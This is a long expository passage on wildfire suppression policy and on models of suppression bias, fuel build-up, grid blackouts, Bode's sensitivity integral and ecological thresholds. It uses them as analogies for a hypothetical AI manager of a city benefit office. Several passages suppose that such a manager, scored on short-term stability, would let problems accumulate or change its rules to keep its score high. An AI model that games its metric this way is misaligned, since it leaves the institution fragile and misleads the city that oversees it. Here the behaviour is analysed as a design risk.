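In 2026 full suppression became official policy again. Richards (2026) reported in *Burgum's wildfire mandate* that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior officials in April that the department's new U.S. Wildland Fire Service should put out every blaze on public lands. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) calls this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend. The Forest Service, which belongs to a different department, adopted the same approach. Its *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (U.S. Forest Service, 2026) puts every unplanned ignition on its land under a full suppression strategy, although it also calls for clearing fuel and for deliberate burning in the areas at highest risk. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that fire officials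 at Interior, rather than land managers, now make the final decision on whether to let a fire burn. The Forest Service's underlying policies still permit letting fires burn, but its chief, Tom Schultz, argued that full suppression was essential in such a hazardous summer.

### More fuel, and only the worst fires

Critics of fire suppression often conflate two of its effects. The first is that unburned fuel accumulates, so putting out a fire today makes a later one harder to put out. Foresters have long called this the fire suppression paradox. The second effect is immediate and doesn't depend on extra fuel. Crews can put out a slow fire in mild weather far more easily than a fast one in a hot wind, so the fires that escape are mostly the extreme ones. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named this the suppression bias and tried to measure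 it.

Part of the bias is arithmetic. Suppose a region has 100 fires a year, 10 of them severe, and crews put out 80 of the 90 mild fires and 2 of the severe ones. The severe share rises from 10 per cent to 44 per cent (8 of 18), even though there are fewer severe fires and no fire has become worse. An AI manager could produce the same pattern. If a benefit office's few remaining crises are all severe, that may simply be because the AI got rid of the mild ones, as the city wanted.

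Kreider and colleagues used a simulation because people fight fires in almost every forest. The model tracks each fire day by day as wind and moisture change. In three of the five scenarios, crews make an initial attack and keep trying to contain the fire if it escapes. They arrive after one hour under Maximum suppression, two under High and four under Moderate. All three are forms of regressive suppression, in which crews remove a larger share of low-intensity fire than of high-intensity fire, much as a regressive tax takes a larger share of small incomes. In the fourth scenario, progressive suppression, crews make no initial attack and concentrate on more intense fire, unless it is too intense to stop. In the fifth, nobody fights the fires.

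The team ran each batch of 1,000 ignitions, with the same weather, through all five scenarios at each of 25 levels of dryness. They did this 40 times, for a total of 5 million simulated fires, and then did the same for 25 levels of fuel. Each range of levels represented 240 years of change.

| Scenario | Share of each fire burning at high severity | Burned area doubles as the climate dries | Burned area doubles as fuel grows |
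|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | Baseline | Every 39 years | Every 94 years |
| Maximum suppression | More than double the baseline | Every 14 years | Every 19 years |
| Progressive suppression | About 15 to 17 per cent below the baseline | Every 44 years | Every 133 years |

In the simulations, maximum suppression raised average fire severity as much as about a century of drying would have. It also concentrated the burning in the largest 1 per cent of fires, which accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought the fires. The actual figure in the United States is 98 per cent, so the simulated pattern is at least realistic.

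Suppression still reduced the total area burned. The faster doubling starts from a much lower base, because crews stop nearly all fires in mild conditions but far fewer in harsh ones. A region can therefore have less fire than it would without crews, even though its fires increase faster. Kreider and colleagues think the speed itself matters, because people adapt to what they consider normal and suppression makes normal conditions change faster.

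The study is evidence only for the bias, because the researchers set the amount of fuel as an input and fires in the model did not affect the fuel available to later ones. They suggest that this makes their estimate of the total effect conservative, which is plausible for forests where fuel does build up. They also concede that progressive suppression is not always safe or practical, that it would probably cause light smoke more often, and that there are fewer opportunities to use it as the climate dries and people build more houses in places that burn.

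### What tree rings and other forests show

Old trees hold records of fire from before suppression began, which researchers need to find out whether fuel build-up matters. A light fire often scars a tree without killing it, and researchers can date the scar by counting rings. Parks and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, compared modern fires with scars from 1,851 sites, according to a passage quoted in Pielke (2025), *The North American Fire Deficit*. In 2020, supposedly a record fire year, 6 per cent of the sites burned, which was the average before 1880. In 1748 the figure was 29 per cent. North American forests have less fire than they used to, despite the recent increase, but the severity of the fires is unprecedented in many places.

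The Jemez Mountains of New Mexico have the densest set of fire scars on the continent. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) counts 102 large fires there between 1508 and 1899. They came about every three years, with a longest gap of 12 years. The fires cleared dead wood and small trees and left an open forest of big, thick-barked pines. After 1899, there was no large fire for 78 years.

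Since 1995, about a quarter of this 240,000-hectare forest has burned at high severity, killing most or all of the trees in those areas. The fires destroyed 35 of the 110 scar sites, where trees had survived repeated fires for centuries. To test whether such fires could have happened before without wiping out the old trees, the researchers repeatedly placed modern-sized patches of severe fire at random on the historical map. No arrangement left the scar record intact. Severe patches before 1900 were generally smaller than 300 hectares, while the Las Conchas fire of 2011 alone burned 43,500 hectares at high severity. In patches that large, surviving trees are too far away to reseed the middle, and shrubs take over. If severe fire continues at its recent rate, about half the forest that stood in 1995 will remain by 2055.

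The Jemez case matches the brittleness argument at nearly every step, including the failure to recover, but it is less clear that suppression was the cause. The last large fire year before the long gap in fires was 1899, six years before the Forest Service existed. Wion and colleagues attribute the gap to a combination of firefighting, livestock that ate the grass that used to carry light fires, and the end of burning by Indigenous people. They hold that a warming climate then made the later fires and the loss of forest worse. The evidence that the lack of fire did harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much of that harm fire crews caused.

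Fuel may also build up near communities, where a fire would do the most harm. Parisien and colleagues (2020), in *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities*, found that about three-quarters of the communities in Canada's boreal forest are surrounded mostly by older forest, with little nearby that has burned in the past 30 years.

Suppression has a better record elsewhere. Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues modelled wildfires in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013). Fire brigades there greatly improved their methods after 1999, and about 43,000 hectares burned between 2000 and 2010. In 100 simulations of the same period without suppression, more land burned every time. In simulations of the next 20 years, strong suppression cut the burned area by up to 89 per cent, in bad climates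 as well as mild ones. Large fires also made up a smaller share of the burned area, down from over 80 per cent to about 70, the opposite of the concentration in the American simulation.

Brotons and colleagues doubted, based on their results, that effective suppression leads to more burning in the long run, but their 20-year simulations are weak evidence on that point. The model drew each year's potential burned area from fire records for 1975 to 1988, so extra fuel could make a fire harder to stop but could not enlarge the area at risk. The model also treated crews as no less effective in a bad week, although the researchers warn that many simultaneous fires could overwhelm them. They did find that suppression undermines itself in one way, because successful crews leave less recently burned ground, which is a good place to stop the next fire.

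Fuel build-up is probably not the main problem in some kinds of vegetation. Brotons and colleagues cite work by the ecologist Max Moritz on Californian shrublands, which concluded that suppression does not cause large fires there in the long term. Wion and colleagues note that severe fire has always been normal in high spruce-fir forests and in lodgepole pine forests, where many cones open only when heated. Researchers disagree even about dry forests. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* reviews trend studies that found severe fire increasing in the Klamath region but not in the eastern Cascades of Oregon and Washington. The studies it reviews disagree about the Sierra Nevada.

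### A model of the fuel

A simple model with invented numbers shows the conditions under which suppression does more harm than good. A forest gains one unit of fuel a year, and lightning starts a fire every five years. An unsuppressed fire burns all the fuel, and its damage equals the square of the fuel burned, so twice the fuel does four times the damage.

If everyone lets the fires burn, each one finds 5 units of fuel and does 25 units of damage, which is 5 a year. Now suppose that crews stop most fires and a share $q$ escapes. Let $N$ be the number of ignitions from one escaped fire to the next, including the one that escapes. That fire finds $5N$ units of fuel and does $25N^2$ of damage. On average $N$ is $1/q$ and $N^2$ is $(2-q)/q^2$, and the average wait between escaped fires is $5/q$ years. So

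$$\text{damage per year} = \frac{25\,(2-q)/q^2}{5/q} = \frac{5\,(2-q)}{q}$$

Stopping 95 per cent of ignitions gives average damage of 195 a year, and stopping 99 per cent gives 995. Better firefighting therefore increases the long-run average damage. When $q$, the share of ignitions that are not stopped, falls to a fifth of its value, fires come a fifth as often, but each does about 25 times the damage.

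The result depends on the assumptions about damage and fuel. If damage is proportional to fuel, all the policies do equally well, because one unit of fuel grows each year and eventually burns, whether in many small fires or a few big ones. If fuel stops growing at 20 units, perhaps because dead wood rots as fast as it falls, suppression does best.

| Policy | Average years between fires | Damage = fuel² | Damage = fuel | Damage = fuel², fuel capped at 20 |
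|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let fires burn | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Stop 95% | 100 | 195 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Stop 99% | 500 | 995 | 1 | 0.8 |

If there is a limit to how much fuel can build up, better firefighting helps. Stopping 95 per cent of fires brings a net benefit if the limit is below about 24 units, and stopping 99 per cent does so if it is below about 52. Shrublands may have a roughly similar low limit, though Moritz's finding could have other explanations.

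This is hard to see from the policy's record. A 50-year period contains ten ignitions, and the chance that crews who stop 95 per cent will stop all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. So in most 50-year periods that start just after a fire, suppression leads to no damage, while the alternative leads to 250 units. A reviewer who looked at one such period would choose suppression, which is the wrong choice in the model. The city that scores its benefit office every month judges it over a far shorter period.

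The Forest Service's letter has the same weakness. In it, Schultz points out that in 2025 the national forests had their highest number of fire starts since 2016, yet the burned area was close to half the ten-year average. The crews clearly did well. But everyone, including Kreider and colleagues, agrees that suppression reduces burned area, and a single good year is almost no evidence of how much fuel is left.

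Fire suppression is also hard to stop once fuel has built up. Suppose crews have kept fire out for a century, and the forest now holds 100 units of fuel. If they let the next fire burn, it does 10,000 units of damage, as much as 2,000 years of small fires. A manager who is reviewed annually would keep suppressing fires, and in a hot, dry year that could well be the right decision for that year. This partly supports Schultz's argument. It is also why foresters set deliberate burns in mild weather, which remove fuel without waiting for lightning.

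The model omits the money spent and the lives lost fighting fires, which count against suppression. According to History News Network, emergency spending in the 1994 season was $965 million, and 34 firefighters died. In June 2026 a wildfire in Colorado killed three federal firefighters. Bellisle and Brown quote Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter, who asked what had been at risk that justified fighting it.

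### What would play the part of fuel in an institution?

The model applies to an institution only if four conditions hold. Something harmful must build up during calm periods without soon levelling off. Small disturbances must discharge it. The damage from its eventual release must rise faster than the amount stored. And the manager's control must sometimes fail. If any of these conditions is missing, the comparison with forest fires gives no reason to tolerate disturbance.

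Debts, grievances and deferred repairs are the obvious candidates.

| What builds up | How a small disturbance might discharge it | Why a large amount might do disproportionate damage | Where the comparison may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent arrears | A rush of claims forces the office to correct payments | Landlords leave together once arrears pass what they will bear | The office could simply pay the arrears off |
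| Grievances | A protest or strike wins a concession | Groups with separate complaints act at once | People forget or move away, and a protest can create new grievances |
| Deferred repairs | A minor breakdown leads to an inspection | Several worn parts fail together | A breakdown may lead to the repair of only the part that broke |

Rent arrears fit the comparison with fuel best. In the invented city, the old office's burst of reassessments cleared shortfalls as a light fire clears fuel, while the AI manager's slower schedule lets them accumulate. Whether this is dangerous depends mainly on how landlords respond. If each extra week of arrears makes about the same number of them withdraw, the damage is proportional to the accumulated arrears, and a calm decade followed by a bad year does no more harm than smaller problems spread evenly over the same period. If landlords tolerate arrears up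 to a point and then leave together, the damage rises much faster than the arrears. The city could find out which is true by asking them.

The fire analogy fits grievances less well than people who use it tend to assume. A fire always uses up fuel, but a strike may settle a dispute or embitter both sides. If it embitters them, allowing the strike adds to their grievances.

An office can also remove its accumulated problems quietly, by paying the arrears or fixing the roof, without suppressing anything or waiting for a crisis. This usually costs less than clearing fuel from a forest. A manager that did this would have both a calm record and a healthy institution. But a manager with a stability objective has little reason to do it, since paying off arrears would push spending away from the budget.

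### A manager that never lets a fire escape

An AI manager might avoid the failures of human crews, but in the model it would have to catch every disturbance to keep damage at zero permanently. Nearly perfect control leads to very high average damage in the long run, because the formula grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. If a manager misses one ignition in 10,000, damage averages about 100,000 units a year, nearly all of it from rare, absurdly large fires.

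That average takes tens of thousands of years to appear, so it should not cause much concern. Over shorter periods, the case for suppression is stronger than its critics usually admit. Over the first 50 years, starting from bare ground, expected damage is 5 a year if all fires burn, about 7.6 if 95 per cent are stopped, and only about 1.8 if 99 per cent are stopped. The 99 per cent policy remains better than letting fires burn for about 85 years. If reform clears an institution's accumulated problems every few decades, or the institution does not last that long, a manager that stops 99 per cent of disturbances does better than one that tolerates them, even when damage rises as the square of the build-up, but otherwise its successors inherit that build-up.

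These figures depend on failures being random, but the suppression bias means that control tends to fail in the worst conditions, and it also fails when demands coincide. Mountain Journal reported that in the summer of 2026 the United States had been at its highest level of firefighting readiness since 18 July, and that requests for help or equipment were still going unanswered. A shortage of staff would affect an AI manager less, because it can process many cases at once. But it depends on networks, data and money, and one event can cut off all three.

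Fires may also get harder to control as fuel builds up. Suppose crews stop 99 per cent of fires at the first ignition after a burn, 98 per cent at the second, and one percentage point fewer at each ignition after that. The long-run damage is then about 77 a year. This is much less than the 995 a year when crews always stop 99 per cent, because fires escape sooner and burn less fuel, but it is still about fifteen times the damage from letting fires burn.

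### Small and large blackouts

Power engineers have an argument of the same form. Among American blackouts, large ones are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. Over much of the range they follow a power law, in which the chance of a blackout of at least size $s$ falls as

$$P(\text{size} \ge s) \propto s^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, blackouts at least ten times as large are a tenth as frequent. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman explain this by the way a grid develops. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a review of smart-grid technology, quotes researchers who describe a slow evolution in which demand rises, companies use the grid as fully as they can, and engineers respond to blackouts by upgrading it. Rising demand and heavy use reduce spare capacity, and upgrades restore it. On this account, a grid settles near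 a critical point, where a local failure can spread to almost any extent. Physicists call this process self-organised criticality.

In a power grid, the load on the lines relative to their capacity plays the part of fuel, and a small blackout can relieve it by prompting an upgrade. If operators prevent small blackouts while demand keeps growing, fewer upgrades follow. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a grid that upgrades in this way. Mitigation sometimes reduced blackouts of every size while leaving the ratio of large to small ones the same. In other cases, efforts to prevent small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

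The evidence from real grids is limited. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* cites an analysis of American data from 1984 to 2006, which found that large blackouts did not become rarer despite efforts to prevent them. That is consistent with the theory, but it would also be consistent with prevention only just keeping up with growing demand.

Later models cast doubt on the idea that grids settle at a critical point. In several of them, a failure produced either a very small blackout or a very large one, with little in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, showed that the same kind of model can produce either this pattern or a power law, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and the rules for how overloaded lines fail. A power law in the records is therefore poor evidence that preventing small blackouts is dangerous.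 The danger depends on whether small failures lead to upgrades that would not otherwise happen, so it is much lower for a grid company that upgrades on a fixed schedule.

### Brittleness with no build-up

A system can also become brittle when nothing accumulates in it. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show this with a different model forest, a grid of 32 by 32 cells that each hold a tree or stand empty. A spark lands on one cell and burns every tree connected to it. The yield is

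$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cells with trees and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share that burns after a spark. If someone plants at random, the yield rises until about 59 per cent of cells have trees. Beyond that the trees link up across the whole grid, and one spark can burn most of them.

A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always in the cell that most improved the expected yield, and reached yields above 90 per cent. The resulting forest has compact stands with firebreaks between them. The stands are small where sparks are common, but large where sparks are rare, because firebreaks take up space that could hold trees.

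Carlson and Doyle call this state highly optimized tolerance. Such a forest withstands the sparks its designer planned for but copes badly with anything else. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly over the whole grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because a random spark is more likely to hit a large stand. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but its yield is far lower to begin with. Carlson and Doyle describe the model as "at best remotely connected with forest management" and offer it as an illustration of engineered systems, including power grids and computer networks.

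The model also casts doubt on the hope that a more capable AI manager would be safer, because such a manager is good at optimising against known risks, and this can leave a system exposed to others. Suppose the city's manager tunes the benefit office to ten years of local rent rises. It keeps staff and reserves where trouble has come before and cuts them elsewhere. The office then handles the next rent rise better than it ever has, but when the payment system fails, the people who could have paid tenants by hand no longer work there. Tolerating a few more rent rises would not help, because the office already copes with those. Carlson and Doyle's remedy is to accept a somewhat lower yield in return for extra firebreaks, which for the office means paying for staff and reserves that it rarely uses.

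## How smoothing short-term swings can push a system over a threshold

When a feedback controller makes fast swings smaller, some other swings have to grow, often the slow ones. The engineer Hendrik Bode worked out this limit in the 1930s, and it applies even where nothing like fuel builds up. In 2015 a team of ecologists and an economist used computer models to argue that this trade-off can tip a lake, a fishery or a pasture over a threshold. Bode's limit is a theorem with clear conditions, but the ecological result depends on thresholds existing, and ecologists disagree about how common they are.

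### Variance by timescale

A single variance figure doesn't show how long swings last. Suppose one benefit office alternates between overspending by £1 million one month and underspending by £1 million the next for ten years. Another overspends by £1 million every month for five years, then underspends by the same amount every month for five. Both records have the same variance, but the first office needs a reserve of £1 million and the second needs £60 million.

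To tell such records apart, statisticians treat each one as a sum of waves of different lengths. A wave with frequency $\omega$ repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ months. The fastest wave that monthly data can show has $\omega = \pi$ and repeats every two months, while very slow waves have $\omega$ close to 0. The total variance is the sum over all of them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\, d\omega$$

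The spectrum, $f(\omega)$, is the variance at each frequency. Engineers call fluctuations white noise if all frequencies have an equal share of the variance, and red noise if low frequencies have a larger share.

### Bode's integral

Let $|S|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies the height of a wave. A value of 0.5 means that the controller halves it, and a value of 2 means that the controller doubles it. For data that come in steps, such as months, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the limit as

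$$\int_0^{2\pi} \ln |S(e^{i\omega})|\, d\omega = 0$$

A controller that damps waves at some frequencies amplifies them at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. On a graph of the logarithm of amplification against frequency, the area below zero, where the controller damps waves, equals the area above zero, where it amplifies them. A controller that halves the waves over one band of frequencies must therefore double them over another band of the same width, or amplify them less over a wider one.

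The result needs several assumptions:

- The system and the controller are linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect, and their rules do not change over time.
- The controller reacts to what has already happened. It cannot offset a shock in the month the shock arrives.
- The system settles down after a shock when the controller is running.
- It would also settle down without the controller.

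If the last assumption fails, the trade-off gets worse. Suppose a deviation would grow by 20 per cent a month if the manager left it alone. The right-hand side is then $2\pi \ln 1.2$, which is positive, so amplification has to outweigh damping. Feedback that has to stop this growth can do less to damp other disturbances.

### A worked example

Let $e_t$ be the surprise in the benefit office's spending in month $t$, in millions of pounds. The surprises have a variance of 1 and are unrelated from month to month. The AI manager learns of a surge only after the money has gone out, so it cannot shrink the surge itself. It can only soften the drop afterwards, and suppose it does this by repeating 60 per cent of the last surprise:

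$$x_t = e_t + 0.6\, e_{t-1}$$

A £1 million surge is now followed by £600,000 of extra spending the next month, and only then does spending return to budget. At frequency $\omega$ this rule multiplies the variance by

$$|1 + 0.6\,e^{-i\omega}|^2 = 1.36 + 1.2\cos\omega$$

| The wave repeats every | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.16 |
| 3 months | 0.76 |
| 4 months | 1.36 |
| 6 months | 1.96 |
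| 12 months | 2.40 |
| Many years | 2.56 |

The variance of the fastest swings falls to 16 per cent of its original level, while that of the slowest rises to 256 per cent. The logarithms of the variance multipliers average zero across all frequencies, as Bode's integral requires, but the multipliers average 1.36, so total variance rises by 36 per cent.

When the logarithms of the multipliers average zero, the multipliers themselves must average at least 1, so feedback of this kind cannot reduce the total variance caused by white noise. It can reduce the variance caused by persistent shocks. If 80 per cent of each month's shock carries over to the next month, spending has a variance of 2.78 without intervention, and a manager that cancels the predictable part can reduce it to 1. This damps the slow waves to 4 per cent of their original variance and more than triples the variance of the fastest.

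Bode's integral does not by itself imply that managers make slow swings worse. In Emami-Naeini and de Roover's process-control example, feedback damps slow disturbances and amplifies fast ones. Designers choose whether the variance falls in slow or fast swings, and a stability objective can lead them to choose badly. Suppose the office did the opposite of smoothing and reversed 60 per cent of each surprise the following month.

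| Rule | Variance of monthly spending | Variance of the change between months | Variance of a 12-month total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Repeat 60% of the last surprise | 1.36 | 1.52 | 29.5 |
| Pay back 60% of the last surprise | 1.36 | 3.92 | 3.1 |

A city that penalises month-to-month changes will prefer the smoothing rule, even though it makes annual spending far less predictable. The city will prefer even more a rule under which the manager never lets any surprise fade. The variance of monthly changes would then drop to 1, half of what it is with no smoothing, but spending would drift without limit.

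The slow swings matter most when there is a threshold. Suppose the council's reserves can cover a year's overspend of up to £7 million, and the surprises follow a bell curve. The reserves then run out in about 2 per cent of years with no smoothing, and in about 10 per cent with the smoothing rule. If the office pays the surprises back, they almost never run out.

### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

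Ecosystems with thresholds are not linear, so Bode's integral does not strictly apply to them. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues used simulations to test whether something similar happens anyway (*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, 2015). They used three well-studied models, each with a good state and a bad one. In each, a manager reduced variance over a few years by adjusting either the random shocks or some part of the ecosystem, according to a weighted average of past years. They compared the results with the same model without this management.

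The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, and some of it settles into the sediment. The water stays clear at phosphorus loads below 1.47 grams per square metre a year, which is the safe operating space. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a murky state with algal blooms.

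In the simulation, a manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to its discharge to counter the effects of recent shocks. This reduces the variance of water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increases it over longer ones. The lake then leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it does without smoothing. The manager changes only the random part of the load, so the collapse at a lower load comes from the timing of the shocks.

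| Model | What the manager smoothed | How | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Phosphorus in the water | Brief changes to a sewage plant's discharge | The clear state ended at a lower phosphorus load |
| Fishery, first version | Shocks from the environment | Direct adjustment of the shocks | The stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate |
| Fishery, second version | The annual catch | Changes to the total catch each year | The stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate |
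| Rangeland | The amount of grass | Burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants | Grass disappeared at a lower cattle density |

This is probably because a lake or a fish stock averages out brief shocks but not long ones. One bad year followed by a good one leaves a stock about where it was, but four bad years in a row can push it past the point of recovery. When the team shifted variance the other way in the rangeland, from slow swings to fast ones, grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density they simulated.

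The second version of the fishery doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average catch, which would have weakened the stock regardless of timing. The first version avoids this problem, but Carpenter and colleagues admit that in many ecosystems no manager could adjust the environmental shocks directly. The lake is the clearest case because a sewage plant can vary its discharge.

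These results all come from computer simulations. Nobody smoothed the phosphorus entering the real Lake Mendota to see whether it would turn green sooner. The team chose models that already contained thresholds, so the simulations could show that smoothing changes when a system crosses a threshold, but not whether real systems have them. The rangeland model is also the one behind Holling's account of African grassland, so it adds little independent support to that case. The researchers describe the models as a limited family and say that no theory for nonlinear systems is as complete as Bode's. They also list other harms of smoothing, including lost warning signals, but take those from earlier studies. *Don't fence me in*, a public summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the research institute of one team member, goes further and claims that managing for predictable outcomes backfires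 "more often than not", but three models chosen for their thresholds cannot show how often this happens.

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Freeman, Anderies and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result, with a different mechanism, from a separate model of a human society. The model, inspired by the archaeology of the Texas coast, simulates hunter-gatherers with two habitats, one productive in winter and the other in summer. People who move between the habitats eat more steadily, and where the seasons differ enough, the land can support more of them. But as the population nears that higher limit, the spare capacity disappears, and a failure in one habitat sends everyone to the other and depletes that too. People who use only one habitat are also at risk, because they are more exposed to changes that last decades.

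In this model, steadiness is dangerous because people use up the margin it creates. For example, a council might cut the benefit office's staff because the past five years were calm.

A manager that tolerates variance can still push a system over a threshold if it tracks that variance over too short a period. *Variance-based control of regime shifts* (García Cantú Ros, Fluschnik and Kropp, 2014) models a manager that exploits a system harder while its recent variance is low and backs off when the variance rises. With an observation window of 10 time units, the system crossed the threshold. The manager backed off for a while, but once the window no longer included the old state, the measured variance fell and the manager resumed exploitation for good. With a window of 11 units, the system repeatedly crossed the threshold and returned, and with 35 it never crossed. Those lengths apply only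 to that model, but a city that scores its manager monthly is in some danger of the outcome seen with the 10-unit window.

### The limits of stabilisation policy

Economists have applied Bode's result to central banks, which try to steady both prices and output by changing interest rates. *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy* (Brock and Durlauf, 2004) sets out the general idea that any policy rule trades variance at some frequencies for variance at others. William Brock also co-authored the lake and fishery simulations, which links the two literatures.

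Brock, Durlauf and Rondina (2008) treat this more fully in *Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis*. They first assume that people base their decisions only on the past. Under that assumption, a policymaker who cannot respond to a shock before it takes effect faces the same conservation law as an engineer. With a single target, less variance at some frequencies means more at others. With two linked targets, such as inflation and output, the law is less strict, and a policy can sometimes reduce the variance of both at every frequency by changing how they move together.

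They then compared the interest-rate rules of past chairmen of the US Federal Reserve with the Taylor rule, a standard formula that raises rates when inflation or output is high. The table shows their results for Paul Volcker, chairman from 1979 to 1987, in a model where people form expectations only from past data. The output gap is the difference between actual output and its sustainable level.

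| Variance of | Taylor rule | Volcker's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, all timescales | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Output gap, all timescales | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Output gap, cycles of 2 to 8 years | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Output gap, cycles of 8 years or more | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Volcker's rule produces lower total variance on both counts, but the last row shows that slow swings in output got larger. This doesn't happen under every rule. In the same model, the rule of Volcker's successor, Alan Greenspan, reduced the slow swings in output from 3.0 to 2.0 and left the faster cycles at 2.2. Carpenter and colleagues cite related work by the same economists as showing that central banks lower short-term variance and raise long-term variance, which is too simple a summary of these figures.

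The law changes when people look ahead. If a central bank commits to a rule, firms and households who see a shock today expect the bank to respond, so they adjust at once. This lets the bank influence the effects of a shock that it could not have acted on in time. Brock and colleagues proved that some rules can then reduce variance at every frequency, though never to zero. In their forward-looking model, Greenspan's rule cut the total variance of output from 9.4 to 4.5 compared with the Taylor rule, with reductions at both slow and medium timescales, and barely changed inflation. Volcker's rule, however, increased slow swings in output from 4.1 to 7.2.

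An AI manager could benefit in the same way if it published its rules and kept to them. If tenants and landlords know that payments will catch up with rents within two months, landlords have less reason to panic when rents jump. They can't rely on the rules if the manager changes them every week to keep the score high. This argument does not apply to collapse, however, because the economists' models are linear and have no thresholds.

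### Would better forecasts remove the trade-off?

An AI manager need not follow a fixed linear rule, but capability alone will not let it escape Bode's limit. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) proved lower bounds on variance that hold for any controller that reacts only to the past, including one that learns. The bounds depend on how uncertain the next disturbance remains once all the earlier ones are known. When shocks follow a bell curve and the system is stable on its own, the bound is the variance of the best forecast's error. In the worked example, past spending does not help predict the next surprise, so no manager that relied only on past spending could bring the monthly variance below 1.

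Information about the future helps. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) shows that when a controller receives some advance notice of a disturbance, the limit differs from Bode's only by a constant, which measures how much information arrives per step. Suppose that data on new tenancies let the manager predict 75 per cent of the variance in next month's surprise, which amounts to one bit of information a month. If it cancels the part it can predict, the variance falls to a quarter at every timescale. If it then applies the smoothing rule to the rest, the slowest swings have 64 per cent of their original variance, compared with 256 per cent without a forecast. The forecast has to explain about 61 per cent of the variance to keep the smoothing rule from making the slowest swings worse.

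A controller that could forecast disturbances exactly and far enough ahead would avoid the trade-off. Liu and Seiler (2026) proved in *Regret of $H_\infty$ Preview Controllers* that as a controller's preview of the disturbance gets longer, its performance approaches that of a controller given the entire future. Their proof assumes an exact preview, but real long-term forecasts are often less reliable than near-term ones, which is the starting point of *Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026). A manager that can respond within a month needs only next month's forecast, but one that has to hire staff or find more flats needs the less reliable forecast for next year.

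Relying on good forecasts can also make the office more vulnerable to change. If the housing market changes so that the manager's predictions are unrelated to the actual surprises, and the manager keeps acting on them, their variance is added to that of the surprises. The total rises to 1.75, which is worse than with no forecast at all.

The manager in the invented city could also have delayed payments, because it saw claims before paying them. Paying each month's surprise claims in twelve equal instalments reduces the variance of spending from 1 to about 0.08, without increasing it at any timescale. This is consistent with Bode's integral because the manager acts before the shock reaches the budget. But the variance of the amount still owed to tenants rises from zero to about 3.5, so variance has moved from the city's accounts to its tenants' rather than from fast swings to slow ones.

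### How often do thresholds appear in nature?

The simulated collapses depend on thresholds, and the largest search for thresholds in field data mostly failed to find any. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) gathered 36 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of how ecosystems respond to a pressure such as warming or pollution. If thresholds were common, responses should fall into separate groups, or their spread should change sharply at some level of pressure, but such patterns were hard to detect. In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the size of the response did change with the strength of the pressure, so the data were not simply too noisy to show anything.

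Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that safe operating spaces are "unlikely to be quantifiable". They found that even weak pressures sometimes had large effects. They also thought that managers who wait for a tipping point may overlook steady damage.

Critics answered that pooling many ecosystems can hide the thresholds of each. If 100 lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at phosphorus loads spread evenly between 1 and 2 grams, their average response is a gentle slope. If the lakes also differ in how much they change, the murky and clear groups blur together. This objection is strong, because simulations by Hillebrand's own team showed that such differences and measurement noise can conceal thresholds. The critics also argued that a rough idea of where a threshold lies is useful, citing behavioural experiments in which people who knew that a resource had a threshold managed to avoid it. Hillebrand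 (2021) replied that he and his colleagues still doubted both that thresholds were everywhere and that they were useful as a framework for management.

Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence again in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*. They acknowledge that thresholds are hard to measure, but list several that researchers have identified with varying certainty. Many fish die when dissolved oxygen falls below 2 millilitres per litre. Forest tends to give way to savanna where annual rainfall is below about 1,500 millimetres. For the Amazon, researchers have proposed a limit of 40 per cent deforestation, or 25 per cent to be cautious, and about 20 per cent has been deforested so far. The oxygen figure shows what fish can tolerate, not that the water would fail to recover, and the Amazon limits are projections. Carl Folke co-wrote the review and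 also worked on the 2015 simulations, so the review is not neutral.

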